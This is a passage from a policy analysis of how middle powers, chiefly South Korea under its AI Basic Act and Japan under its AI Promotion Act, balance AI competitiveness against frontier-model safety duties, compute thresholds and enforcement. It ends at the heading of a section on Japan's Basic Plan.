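# How middle powers balance AI competitiveness against safety in their AI laws

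## What middle powers are and what their lawmakers have to decide

In AI policy, a middle power is a country that cannot compete with the United States or China in building the most capable AI but still tries to influence how the technology is developed, used and governed. This definition comes from *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance*, a 2026 paper by Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues for the London think tank Chatham House. South Korea, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Canada, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Singapore fit the definition. Their lawmakers have to decide how strictly to regulate a technology whose most advanced versions mostly come from abroad, and judge whether strict rules would leave their countries further behind.

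Middle powers produce far fewer notable AI models than the United States or China. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the United States released 50 in 2025, China 30 and South Korea five, while Canada, France and the United Kingdom released one each. The dataset is hand-picked, so these figures indicate only orders of magnitude. The chart covers selected countries and omits Japan, Singapore and the UAE. Singapore and the UAE are well ahead of the United States in using generative AI, at 61% and 54% of the population against 28.3%, according to The Next Web's (2026) summary of the same index.

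The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found no consensus definition of a middle power and no agreed list of such countries, so governments can claim the title for themselves. Higgott (2026) considers the older picture of middle powers as "good international citizens" outdated and describes countries that hedge between the great powers issue by issue.

Two of the seven, France and Britain, are awkward cases. The main rules for frontier developers in France come from the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission enforces, so France exerts much of its influence as one of 27 member governments. Britain hosts Google DeepMind, one of the world's leading AI laboratories, but an American company owns it, and Stanford HAI credits DeepMind's research to Google when ranking organisations. Britain has few other frontier developers.

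### Frontier duties, soft law and the language of the race

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A frontier duty is a legal obligation on the developer of such a model because of the model's capability or scale, regardless of how it is used. The best-known examples are in the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of models that the Act classes as posing "systemic risk" must notify the Commission and take steps to keep the models safe and secure. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding information, running its own evaluations, having a model recalled from the market, and imposing fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

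Many AI rules instead depend on what a system is used for. They cover systems that can seriously affect life, safety or basic rights, which EU law calls high-risk and Korean law calls high-impact AI. A bank's credit-scoring program may fall under such a rule even though it isn't a frontier model. A country can therefore regulate AI in some detail without placing any requirements on frontier developers.

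Soft law covers guidelines, codes and voluntary commitments that carry no legal penalty. AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, have relied on it for much of their work. Britain launched the first in 2023 and has since renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). Ministers told the UK Parliament that it would build the state's own capacity for safety testing and research. Such institutes are most useful when they can evaluate a model before the public can use it, which is called pre-release testing.

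Sovereign AI is a policy of securing national control over some, though not all, of the chips, data, models or services that a country's use of AI depends on. Varela Sandoval and colleagues conclude that even the two superpowers cannot be fully self-sufficient.

Race framing presents AI policy as a contest between countries, usually to build the largest and most powerful models, in which caution means falling behind. WiredGov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) counters that using AI at scale often matters as much, and that models close to the frontier are good enough for most purposes. How much a safety rule appears to harm a country's competitiveness depends on which race the country is trying to win. Middle powers gain little by relaxing their rules to pursue the most powerful model, since they are not in a position to build it anyway. But if they are competing for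 data centres, investment and widespread use, a rule that drives companies away does them real harm.

### Measuring a model by its training compute

A law that places duties on frontier models needs a test for which models it covers. The usual test is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. This is different from FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a law treats a model as needing extra safety measures. The AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and the other common figure in frontier rules is 10²⁶.

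For large language models that use all their parameters on every piece of text, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or fragments of words it learns from. The six is the sum of about two operations per parameter to process each token during training and about four more to work backwards and correct the parameters.

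Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens:

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (17 × 10¹²) ≈ 10²⁵ operations

A model with 500 billion parameters and 33 trillion tokens comes out about ten times higher:

6 × (500 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 10²⁶ operations

Developers can also calculate the number of operations from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed actually achieved. In one example, the European Commission assumes that Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and achieves 50% of it. On those assumptions, 10,000 H100s would need about 23 days to reach 10²⁵ operations and nearly eight months to reach 10²⁶.

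Few companies in the seven countries work at this scale. The research group Epoch AI identified 33 models above 10²⁵ operations in a list running to mid-2025. Apart from Google DeepMind, the only developer on the list from these countries was Mistral, of Paris, with two models estimated at 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

Compute is a rough proxy for capability, partly because it doesn't reflect the quality of the data or the training method. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B achieves results comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks, with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Compute can also understate the capability of a distilled model, which is trained on the outputs of a stronger one, because the Commission's guidelines exclude the compute used to train the stronger model.

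A model can also perform above what its training compute would suggest if it uses more computing after training, either by working longer on each question or by trying many answers and keeping the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could lift models below a threshold to the level of those above it, but adds that many of the techniques then in use stopped helping beyond a certain point. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) sensibly concludes that thresholds remain useful as a first filter but are not enough to regulate AI on their own.

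Outsiders without access to company records also struggle to estimate how much compute a model was trained with. The Commission lets developers use any method they judge accurate to within 30%, but when Epoch AI tested its method of inferring compute from benchmark scores, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It could not say with confidence whether another 22 models were above the threshold. A fixed threshold will also cover more models as training runs grow, so Epoch AI expects regulators either to cope with a large number of them or to raise the threshold.

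### The arguments for and against binding rules

The case against binding rules usually starts with investment. AI companies can choose where to put offices and data centres, so a country that regulates alone may lose them to one that does not. Varela Sandoval and colleagues link Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan to commitments of more than £14 billion. A government might fear losing sums that large, but the figure is not evidence that a safety duty would have deterred the investment.

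A second worry is that a foreign developer facing a costly obligation in a small market may launch there late or not at all. This threat is more credible against Singapore than against the European Union, which has a far larger market. How much a delay would hurt depends on what *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) calls the "frontier premium", meaning how far the best systems outperform cheaper, widely available ones such as open-source models. If the premium is small, local hospitals and manufacturers can manage with the cheaper systems for a while, but if it is large, they fall behind competitors that have the best ones.

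Critics also say that regulation burdens local firms, which have fewer lawyers than the American giants, but the burden depends on the kind of rule. A duty that applies only to models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations would fall almost entirely on foreign companies, with Mistral the main exception on Epoch AI's list, while rules about how AI is used affect domestic banks, clinics and start-ups. The objection is therefore fairly weak against duties on frontier models, at least until a sovereign AI policy produces a national developer large enough to train one.

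Frontier AI models can harm a country that does not build them. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) cites a 2017 attack as a warning of what AI-assisted attacks could do. In that attack, self-spreading malicious code disrupted hospitals across England and affected more than 200,000 computer systems worldwide. The commentary doubts that middle powers can prevent an AI cyber crisis through regulation. That seems right, since a domestic law does little to stop an attacker in a third country who uses a foreign model. Binding rules are more likely to work against harms from products sold at home.

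Supporters add that clear rules build trust and so encourage businesses to adopt AI. Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the European Commission, made this argument when the guidelines came out, saying that legal certainty helps companies "innovate with confidence", according to EUbusiness. But she was defending the Commission's own rules, and the evidence from adoption rates is mixed at best. Singapore, which relies largely on voluntary frameworks, has one of the highest rates of AI adoption in the world.

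A stronger argument for legislation is that it can give governments information that developers don't publish. The largest developers publish less than they used to. Stanford HAI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive systems, and that developers released 80 of 95 notable models in 2025 without the training code. A government with a legal right to ask can obtain such facts and test the model itself. Without that right, it depends on what the developer is willing and able to share, which can change.

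### From Bletchley to Claude Mythos

Governments first took up the risks of frontier AI together at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. There, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to a declaration on these risks and the need to work together on them (UK government, 2023). South Korea and France were to host the next meetings (SiliconANGLE, *28 countries sign Bletchley Declaration on AI safety*, 2023). In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments on frontier safety.

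The emphasis had shifted by the Paris summit in February 2025, which the organisers called the AI Action Summit. President Emmanuel Macron spoke of sovereignty and "strategic self-determination", which were also themes of French domestic policy. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration, but the United States and China both endorsed the one that followed the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that 88 countries and international organisations endorsed it at first, and CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* later put the number above 90. The declaration's principles, on matters such as access to AI and trust, were voluntary. Some participants who had hoped for a way for middle powers to shape the technology left with mixed feelings.

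Two months later, on 7 April 2026, a company's decision made the question of access much more concrete. The American developer Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. The model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic feared that attackers would use the same capability. It gave access to named partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

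The US government also had access, as did Britain's AISI, which published an evaluation of the model in April. Anthropic offered the European Union access after talks. Most other governments and central banks had no access, according to Chatham House, even though the vulnerable software ran on their systems too. On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was extending the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. It also predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within six to 12 months, so early access gave defenders only a temporary head start.

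Ten days after that expansion, the US government issued an export control order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order barred every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using Mythos 5 and its more limited public version, Fable 5, and cited national security without giving details. Anthropic disputed the reasons but could comply only by switching both models off for all customers, including Americans. The government also held back OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that it later lifted both restrictions.

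In April a company decided who could use a dangerous model, and in June a foreign government took that decision. A middle power could not have restored access by imposing a duty on frontier AI in its own law, because South Korean or Canadian law cannot make an American company supply a model that the US government forbids it to export. Close cooperation also offered limited protection. AISI helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but the British think tank IPPR reports in *Locked in* (November 2026) that the United States has asked developers to withhold new models from the institute.

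## South Korea: a binding AI law with light penalties

South Korea regulates AI through one general law, the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust (AI Basic Act), which took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act places binding duties on companies, including a frontier duty for developers of very large models, but the penalties are light. The highest fine is 30 million won, about $21,000, and the Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the Act, has promised not to impose fines for at least a year, barring exceptional cases.

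### How 19 bills became one act

Members of the National Assembly introduced 19 AI bills in 2024 and then merged them. Five came from the governing party of the time, 12 from the opposition and two from both sides together, according to *National Assembly Passes the AI Basic Act* (2024), a note by the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim. The Assembly passed the merged text on 26 December 2024, during the crisis that followed President Yoon Suk Yeol's declaration of martial law. The law professor Choi writes in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* that it still had "overwhelming bipartisan support". The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) describes the law as the first comprehensive one at national level, though the European Union had already adopted its AI Act.

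Under Article 1, the Act aims to protect human rights and dignity "while strengthening national competitiveness", as translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University (*Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, 2025). The Korea Legislation Research Institute's list of articles (2026) gives a rough idea of the balance between the two aims. As amended in January 2026, the Act has 17 articles on developing AI technology and the AI industry, including training data, start-ups and data centres, and ten on ethics and trust. Six of those ten, Articles 31 to 36, cover the responsibilities of companies.

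The Act also requires the science minister to draw up a plan every three years to promote AI and national competitiveness. The plan for 2026 to 2028, the National AI Strategy Committee's *Republic of Korea AI Action Plan* (2026), aims to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. Its 12 areas of work include computing infrastructure, Korean AI models, defence and "regulatory innovation". The goal is realistic given how many notable models South Korea already releases, and the country could come third without catching up with the United States or China.

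It is hard to know how strict the Act would have been without this ambition, since lawmakers from both sides wanted to support industry anyway. The influence is easier to see in the enforcement decree, the government regulation that fills in the Act's details. In its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, published on 12 November 2025, the Ministry of Science and ICT said it had "focused on promoting rather than regulating", with the growth of the domestic industry in mind. In the same document, the minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, called the decree an "institutional cornerstone" for South Korea's position among the top three. The same ministry helps to write the national plan, supports AI companies and polices them.

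### Korean models and the top-three goal

The government wants South Korea to have its own AI models. In November 2026, Bae said that the state and private companies had together developed independent models, AI chips and large computing resources. He said the government would use these to reach a world-class level quickly, according to *AI Legislation to Put Amending Existing Laws First* (Kim Dong-won, 2026). One new task force is to test at least ten combinations of Korean models and Korean AI chips, build three services from them, and deploy these services at five or more public or industrial sites. Another is to plan how to secure at least a trillion tokens of training data in Korean and in specialist fields.

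In July 2026 the presidential office also presented a scheme to give the public free access to AI as a way of securing "AI sovereignty". According to Choi Ki-chang's *AI Sovereignty Through AI for Everyone* (2026), Kim Yong-beom, the president's policy chief, said the state would carry the risk at the start and withdraw once the market could sustain itself. These projects are mostly meant to supply Korean models that hospitals, factories and offices can use.

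### Transparency for generative AI

Under Article 31, companies that offer products or services using generative AI or high-impact AI must tell users in advance that they use AI, for instance in the terms of service, in a manual or on the screen. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) explains that the duties apply to companies that develop AI and to those that build someone else's AI into a product, but not to people who merely use the product.

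A company must also label what its generative AI produces. For most output, a watermark that only software can read is acceptable, although the draft decree also required some guidance that people can read. Deepfakes need a label that users can clearly recognise, and the company has to take users' age and physical condition into account. Under the ministry's guidance, a chatbot or game whose output stays inside the service can use a logo or a pop-up, but a video that users can download and share needs clearer marking, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government summary for American exporters.

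There are exceptions where the use of AI is obvious and where a company uses it only for its own internal business.

### Duties for high-impact AI

The law treats an AI system as high-impact if it can significantly affect human life, safety or basic rights and a company or public body uses it in one of the areas listed in Article 2. The areas are energy, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear facilities, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, decisions such as hiring and lending, transport, government decisions that affect the public, and the assessment of schoolchildren. The government can add other areas by decree.

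Under Article 33, companies assess for themselves whether their system qualifies. If they are unsure, they can ask the ministry, which under the draft decree has 30 days to answer and can extend this once by another 30. The ministry considers the area of use and the severity and frequency of the risks to basic rights.

A company whose system qualifies has to do the following under Article 34:

- write and run a plan for managing risks;
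- prepare to explain the system's results, the main criteria behind them and the data used in training;
- set up measures to protect users;
- put people in charge of supervising the system;
- keep records of all this for five years.

It must publish the main points, along with the names and contact details of the supervisors, but may leave out trade secrets. The draft decree was also meant to spare companies duplicate work. If the developer has met its obligations, the ministry treats the company that offers the service as having met them too. Equivalent steps under another law, such as the one on digital medical products, also count.

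Article 35 is weaker because it asks companies to make an effort to assess how high-impact AI would affect people's basic rights before they offer it, but does not require them to. The incentive is commercial, since public bodies must give priority to products that have been assessed. That may work for a company that sells to hospitals or ministries, but a private recruitment firm has much less reason to carry out an assessment.

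### Safety duties for the largest models

Article 32 requires developers of frontier AI, which lawyers call high-performance AI, to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout its life cycle, set up a system for managing them, and submit the results to the science minister. This would give the government information that developers often keep to themselves, but they do not need the ministry's approval to release a model.

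Under the decree, a system falls under Article 32 only if it meets three conditions:

1. its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations in total to train it;
2. it uses state-of-the-art AI technology;
3. it is likely to have a broad and significant effect on basic rights.

Only the first of these criteria is numerical, so a developer above the compute threshold could still argue that its model does not meet one of the others. The third also does not clearly cover some of the dangers that worry governments most. For example, a model that is unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities threatens hospitals and power grids, but its developer might argue that any effect on basic rights depends on what attackers do with it.

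No model is publicly known to meet all three conditions. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list included no models from Korean developers, even though its threshold was a tenth of the compute that the decree requires. The duty is therefore likely to affect American and perhaps Chinese companies in the near term.

In its notes to the draft decree, the ministry mentions both the European Union's stricter threshold of 10²⁵ and California's threshold of 10²⁶. It chose California's, so a future Korean developer could train a model with ten times as much compute before the duty could apply.

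The threshold is a cumulative total of 10²⁶ operations, but some accounts describe it as 10²⁶ operations per second. An English version of the ministry's release makes this mistake in its main text, though its annex gives the total correctly. Performing 10²⁶ operations every second would take about 100 billion Nvidia H100 chips running at peak speed. Companies reach the cumulative total by running far fewer chips for months.

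### From an inspection to a fine

Enforcement starts with a fact-finding investigation under Article 40, in which the ministry can inspect a company to find out whether it has broken the rules. Under the draft decree, the ministry can skip the inspection if it already has enough evidence or if someone made the complaint for improper reasons.

The ministry can order a company to correct any breach it finds. It can also order a company to suspend a service that threatens safety, according to Cooley, an American law firm. Suspension is potentially the Act's most powerful sanction, because losing access to Korean customers would cost a large company far more than the fine.

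Whether a company risks a fine straight away depends on what it has done wrong. The summaries by Cooley and Shin & Kim give this picture:

| Breach | What the ministry can do |
|---|---|
| Failing to tell users in advance about generative or high-impact AI | Fine of up to 30 million won |
| Failing to label AI-generated output | Corrective order |
| Failing to take the safety measures for high-impact AI | Corrective order |
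| Failing to appoint a required domestic representative | Fine of up to 30 million won |
| Refusing an inspection or disobeying an order | Fine of up to 30 million won |

Neither firm lists a direct fine for breaching the duty on frontier AI developers. A developer that failed to report its risk assessment would apparently be fined only if it then refused an inspection or disobeyed an order.

Article 36 requires foreign companies without an address or office in South Korea to appoint a domestic representative if they meet any of three thresholds. These are total revenue of at least 1 trillion won in the previous year, AI revenue of at least 10 billion won in that year, or an average of more than a million Korean users a day over its last three months. The representative submits the safety results for high-performance AI and deals with the ministry on high-impact systems. For a company with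 1 trillion won in revenue, the maximum fine for not having a representative is 0.003% of annual revenue.

The final decree appears to be easier on smaller foreign companies than the draft was. Under the draft, a company below these levels would also have needed a representative if the ministry asked it for documents after an incident. Under the final version, as Shin & Kim describe it, such a company needs one only if the ministry has fined it for violating a corrective order.

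### What the grace period covers

Accounts differ on what the grace period covers. Cooley mentions only fines. Shin & Kim and the International Trade Administration say the ministry will also hold off on investigations, except in very serious cases such as those involving deaths or human rights violations. Shin & Kim say the pause also covers corrective orders.

In a November 2025 release, the ministry promised a grace period of at least a year for administrative fines, but not for investigations. It said it was still collecting opinions on how the period would work and how long it would last. Two weeks earlier, Bae had told the Assembly that start-ups felt "significant pressure" from the prospect of investigations and that the ministry was considering a grace period, Asia Business Daily reported. Cooley's summary relies on the draft decree, while Shin & Kim, writing in February 2026, refer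 to two later ministry announcements.

The ministry most likely promised at first to suspend only fines, then extended the suspension to investigations by the time the Act took effect. Its November text confirms only the suspension of fines. The evidence that investigations are also suspended comes from the law firm's and the US government's summaries of what the ministry announced later. If those summaries are right, the ministry will do very little enforcement in the first year. Companies are still legally required to comply, and a help desk answers their questions in the meantime.

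### Objections from companies and rights groups

Soon after the Act passed, at an Assembly hearing in February 2025, industry representatives asked for a grace period of two to three years and complained about watermarks, the definition of high-impact AI and the ministry's investigative powers, according to Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time*. In October, Hwang Jeonga, a Democratic Party lawmaker who had sponsored one of the 19 original bills, called for the rules on investigations and fines to be loosened, saying they could hold back the industry.

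In *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), ITIF, an American think tank that favours light regulation of technology, objects to the Act's broad definitions and "blunt regulatory triggers". It wants the Act to cover only systems that create new problems for government. Some Korean companies were similarly worried that the test for high-impact AI was still unclear six months after the Act took effect, according to Edaily's *Half a Year of the AI Basic Act* (2026).

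The complaint about uncertainty is more convincing than the one about penalties. A $21,000 fine won't change where a company invests, but a start-up with ten employees may lose weeks working out whether its recruitment software counts as high-impact AI, and an inspection could take more time. The ministry has responded with guidelines, the help desk and promised funding for certification and impact assessments. It described its approach as "minimum necessary regulation" when it first presented the decree in September 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*.

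Industry said the regulation in the draft decree would "hinder AI competitiveness", while civil society groups called it "virtually non-existent", according to Lee Sang-eun (2025) of the newspaper Hankyung. The groups' phrase is close to the truth about enforcement in 2026, but it is too strong as a description of the duties, because Article 34 requires real work from a lender or hospital with high-impact AI.

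The Act also excludes AI that serves only national defence or national security. The ministry replied that the European Union's AI Act has a similar exclusion. It does, but South Korea's Act still doesn't cover purely military AI, even though the national plan lists AI-based defence among its priorities. The word "only" narrows the gap somewhat, because an army purchase doesn't by itself exempt a general-purpose model that civilians also use.

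### Amendments in 2026

The Assembly first amended the Act at the end of December 2025, before it had taken effect. The amendment dealt mainly with promoting AI. It widened the National AI Strategy Committee's remit, defined training data and created a legal basis for AI research institutes, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*.

Some of these changes started on 22 January 2026 and the rest on 21 July. Since July, public bodies have had to consider AI products first when they buy, and the government has had to support people who struggle to use AI. The ministry proposed that these people include job seekers, farmers, fishers and employees of small companies outside the Seoul region, according to Shin & Kim's *Draft Amendment to the AI Basic Act Decree* (2026).

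Lee Kyung-tae (2026) reported on 13 October, in *AI Basic Act Amendment Passes*, that another amendment would require public projects that produce training data to make it available through a national platform called AI Hub.

Lawmakers were meanwhile proposing changes to the rules on risk, introducing nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August, according to Ahn Se-jun's *From Managing High-Risk AI to Easing Labels* (2026). By 7 August, seven had gone to the Assembly's science committee and two were still open for public comment.

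Kim Sung-won, of the conservative People Power Party, and nine colleagues introduced the most important bill for frontier AI four months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. It would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. The sponsors argue that high-performance models have made new threats real and that the Act has no proper system for dealing with them.

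The power to designate models would address a weakness in Article 32, because the government could act on a model's capabilities even if its training compute or its effect on basic rights fell short of the decree's conditions. The government would need good information to use this power well, and that would be hardest to get for a foreign model not on sale in South Korea. If the power were badly defined, it could also leave developers unsure which models might be designated next.

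Kim Hyun, of the governing Democratic Party, proposed rules on AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Companies would have to set limits on an agent's authority in advance and manage the risk of security failures and errors when it connects to other systems. A related bill from Chae Hyun-il would require public bodies to run security reviews and control access before using AI.

Other bills would lighten or clarify the duties:

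- Kim Woo-young would drop the labelling requirement where AI only helps with simple editing, such as correcting colours or generating a background.
- Ahn Cheol-soo would divide the labelling work, so that developers add a mark that machines can read and service companies add one that people can recognise.
- Lee Hoon-ki would state in law that companies may train AI on data that isn't personal.

A bill from Jeon Jong-deok, of the small Progressive Party, would extend the definition of high-impact AI to systems that assign work or manage staff. Article 2 currently gives hiring as an example, but not decisions about existing employees. Another bill would add children and teenagers to the groups that the state must protect.

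Four of these sponsors, Kim Sung-won, Ahn Cheol-soo, Lee Hoon-ki and Kim Woo-young, had also sponsored bills that went into the original Act. Lawmakers from both main parties want to adjust the labelling rules and add new security duties.

### The November framework and the dispute over loans

By autumn 2026 the number of AI bills had become a problem. Lawmakers had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the four years of the previous Assembly. On 6 November the National AI Strategy Committee adopted a framework to guide ministries when they write or amend AI laws. Ha Jung-woo, the committee's vice-chair, said the aim was to make the law predictable for companies and reassuring for citizens (Cho Byeo-ri, 2026, *Strengthening Consistency Across Ministries' AI Legislation*).

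Under the framework, ministries should amend the AI Basic Act or other existing laws before proposing a new one. When regulating companies, they should clarify current standards rather than add duties. If misuse of AI becomes a real danger to people's lives, bodies or basic rights and existing laws can't deal with it, the government should legislate quickly. This approach suits visible harms such as deepfakes, but it is less suited to a model that could do severe damage the first time someone misuses it, because new rules depend on a danger that has already materialised.

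The preference for existing laws has two exceptions. For defence and national security, ministries are to consider a separate law first, which would begin to fill the gap that the AI Basic Act leaves. They may also propose separate laws where speed matters for competitiveness, and the framework gives AI data centres as an example.

The committee set up seven task forces at the same meeting. One has until June 2027 to find ten additions to the national plan that would prepare the country for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Another has until March 2027 to design a way of checking AI security and at least three scenarios for failure and recovery in AI data centres. These state preparations put no new obligations on developers.

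Ten days later, speakers at a policy seminar in Seoul said the existing duties were still uncertain. Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at the firm Bae, Kim & Lee, gave the example of a bank that builds its own AI to screen loan applications (Kim Dong-won, 2026, *How Far Does High-Impact AI Extend?*). Because the Act applies to companies that "provide" AI, the bank could argue that it provides loans and uses the AI only internally, so it has no duty to tell applicants about it. Applicants who didn't know that AI was involved would find it hard to challenge its decision. Kang did not say that this reading was correct, but wanted the government to rule it out.

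Kang also asked whether high-impact AI includes systems that set insurance premiums or trade shares automatically, and how to treat a loan score that an employee consults before making the final decision. Jung Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, argued that the Act has too few provisions for compensating victims when an AI agent causes harm, or for dividing responsibility between the developer and the company that runs the system. But Jung also wanted the government to study the social and economic effects of any new rule before adopting it.

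The government said the same day that it would revise the Act to support innovation by companies. The grace period runs until at least 22 January 2027, and the ministry can extend it.

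## Japan: a promotion law without penalties

Japan's AI law, usually called the AI Promotion Act, has no fines and sets no special duties for developers of frontier models. It obliges companies to cooperate with government policy and lets the government investigate harms and give advice. Japan's parliament passed it on 28 May 2025, five months after South Korea's Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, and it took full effect on 1 September. By November 2026, however, the government was preparing a bill to add safety duties and penalties for providers of the most capable AI.

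### From weighing binding rules to promoting AI

In the first half of 2024, the government was still considering binding rules. In May, its AI Strategy Team produced *On the Approach to AI Regulation* (2024), which covered the merits of soft law, when to apply binding law instead, and how to treat developers of high-risk AI. The Cabinet Office set up a study group in July to consult on the question, according to *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law* by the law firm White & Case. The group released its *Interim Report* (2025) in February 2025, and the Diet passed the Act less than four months later.

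The Cabinet Office's overview of the Act gives two reasons for it: Japan lagged in developing and using AI, and many people were anxious about the risks. Japan addressed the second mostly through existing laws. A Cabinet Office summary from November 2025 describes the Act as an addition to the criminal code and industry-specific laws, and sets the goal of making Japan the easiest country in which to develop and use AI, usually translated as "the most AI-friendly country in the world".

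The government cited evidence that Japan lagged in AI, including Stanford's 2024 AI Index, which ranked it 12th in private AI investment, according to *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, an analysis by the American data policy think tank FPF. The government's first *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025) added that people did not yet actively use AI in daily life and work, and that even some smaller economies were ahead of Japan in investment and development.

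These figures explain why the government wanted to promote AI, but they are weak evidence that binding rules would have held the industry back. Japan fell behind while relying on voluntary guidelines, so strict AI regulation can't have been the cause. A light law could at most avoid adding a new deterrent. FPF also points out that data, computing power and talent affect where companies invest.

### What the Act contains

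White & Case describes the Act as a "fundamental law", a type of Japanese law that sets basic policies and broad rules for a subject. The detail comes later, in plans, guidelines and more specific laws. Article 10 requires the government to take the legislative and financial measures needed to promote AI, which gives it a basis for proposing stricter rules.

Most of the principles in Article 3 of the *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025) are about growth. According to the official translation, policy should keep the ability to develop AI in Japan and make Japanese AI industries more competitive internationally. One paragraph covers the risk that people could misuse AI for crime, or in ways that leak personal information or infringe copyright, and calls for transparency and other necessary measures.

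Under Article 7, companies that develop or provide AI products, or use AI in their business, are to "endeavor" to use AI actively and "must cooperate" with national and local government measures. Cooperation is therefore a legal duty for companies, though the Act sets no penalty for breaching it. FPF describes it as a non-binding duty to "endeavor to cooperate", but its summary relies on a machine translation. The official version uses that softer wording for universities and citizens.

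The government's main power over companies is in Article 16. Under this article, the government gathers information on AI, analyses cases in which wrongful or inappropriate use has infringed people's rights, and considers what to do about them. It can then give companies guidance, advice and information, or "take other necessary measures". Article 13 requires the government to write guidelines in line with international norms.

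The Act also created an AI Strategic Headquarters, which the prime minister chairs and which includes every other minister. It drafts the AI Basic Plan, which the Cabinet then adopts. The headquarters can request documents and explanations from ministries and local authorities, and may ask a company for help when it finds this particularly necessary. A final clause requires the government to review how the Act is working and change it if necessary, but sets no date for the review.

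### The risks of ignoring guidance

A company that ignores guidance under the Act faces no fine. Officials can't order it to change a product or suspend a service, though the South Korean ministry can. If the company's conduct also breaks another law, such as the criminal code or the data protection act, it can be penalized under that law.

The practical risk for companies is bad publicity. FPF cites Japanese news reports that the government could probably name companies in serious cases, and Chambers' legal guide *AI Regulation in Japan* says officials may disclose information publicly. Article 16 doesn't mention naming companies, so this power would have to come from the phrase "other necessary measures". FPF thinks being named could be a powerful deterrent in Japan, where companies value their reputation highly.

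A company that refuses to cooperate also gives the government a reason to ask the Diet for stronger powers. But a single company has little reason to worry about this, because a new law would also apply to its competitors.

### The request to X over Grok

An early test of the law came in January 2026, when users of Grok, the AI service on Elon Musk's social network X, made sexualised images of real women and minors. The Cabinet Office asked X to make immediate improvements. On 16 January Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy, said that the company had not responded and that the government would consider every option, including legal measures, according to Reuters' *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026). The Malaysian news agency Bernama reported that if nothing improved, the government might issue guidance under the AI law, which X could also ignore without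 penalty.

Two days before Onoda spoke, Grok's developer, xAI, said it had stopped users from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, Reuters reported. Japan's request probably contributed little to this change, because Britain and Canada were also investigating, and Malaysia and Indonesia had temporarily blocked Grok. The AI Promotion Act gives the Japanese government no power to block a service.

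xAI also used location to block the creation of such images "where it's illegal", but didn't list the countries. The Act doesn't make any kind of image illegal, so whether this block protected people in Japan depended on other Japanese laws.

In November 2026 a government working group recorded that some companies had not cooperated with investigations under Article 16. It did not name the companies or the investigations, so it is unclear whether X was one of those companies.

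The government was able to make much more specific demands of X under a different statute, the Information Distribution Platform Act, which requires large platforms to publish a yearly report on how they handle posts that infringe people's rights. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Recommendations, etc. Concerning Violations of the Publication Obligations* (2026), issued on 24 July, found that X, Google, Meta and two Japanese companies, Dwango and Shonan Seibu Home, had broken this rule. The ministry told them to correct and republish their reports by 31 August or, if that was technically difficult, to get the next year's right. X and Google also had to submit an improvement plan by the same date, and all five have to report on their progress until April 2027.

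### The first Basic Plan and the business guidelines

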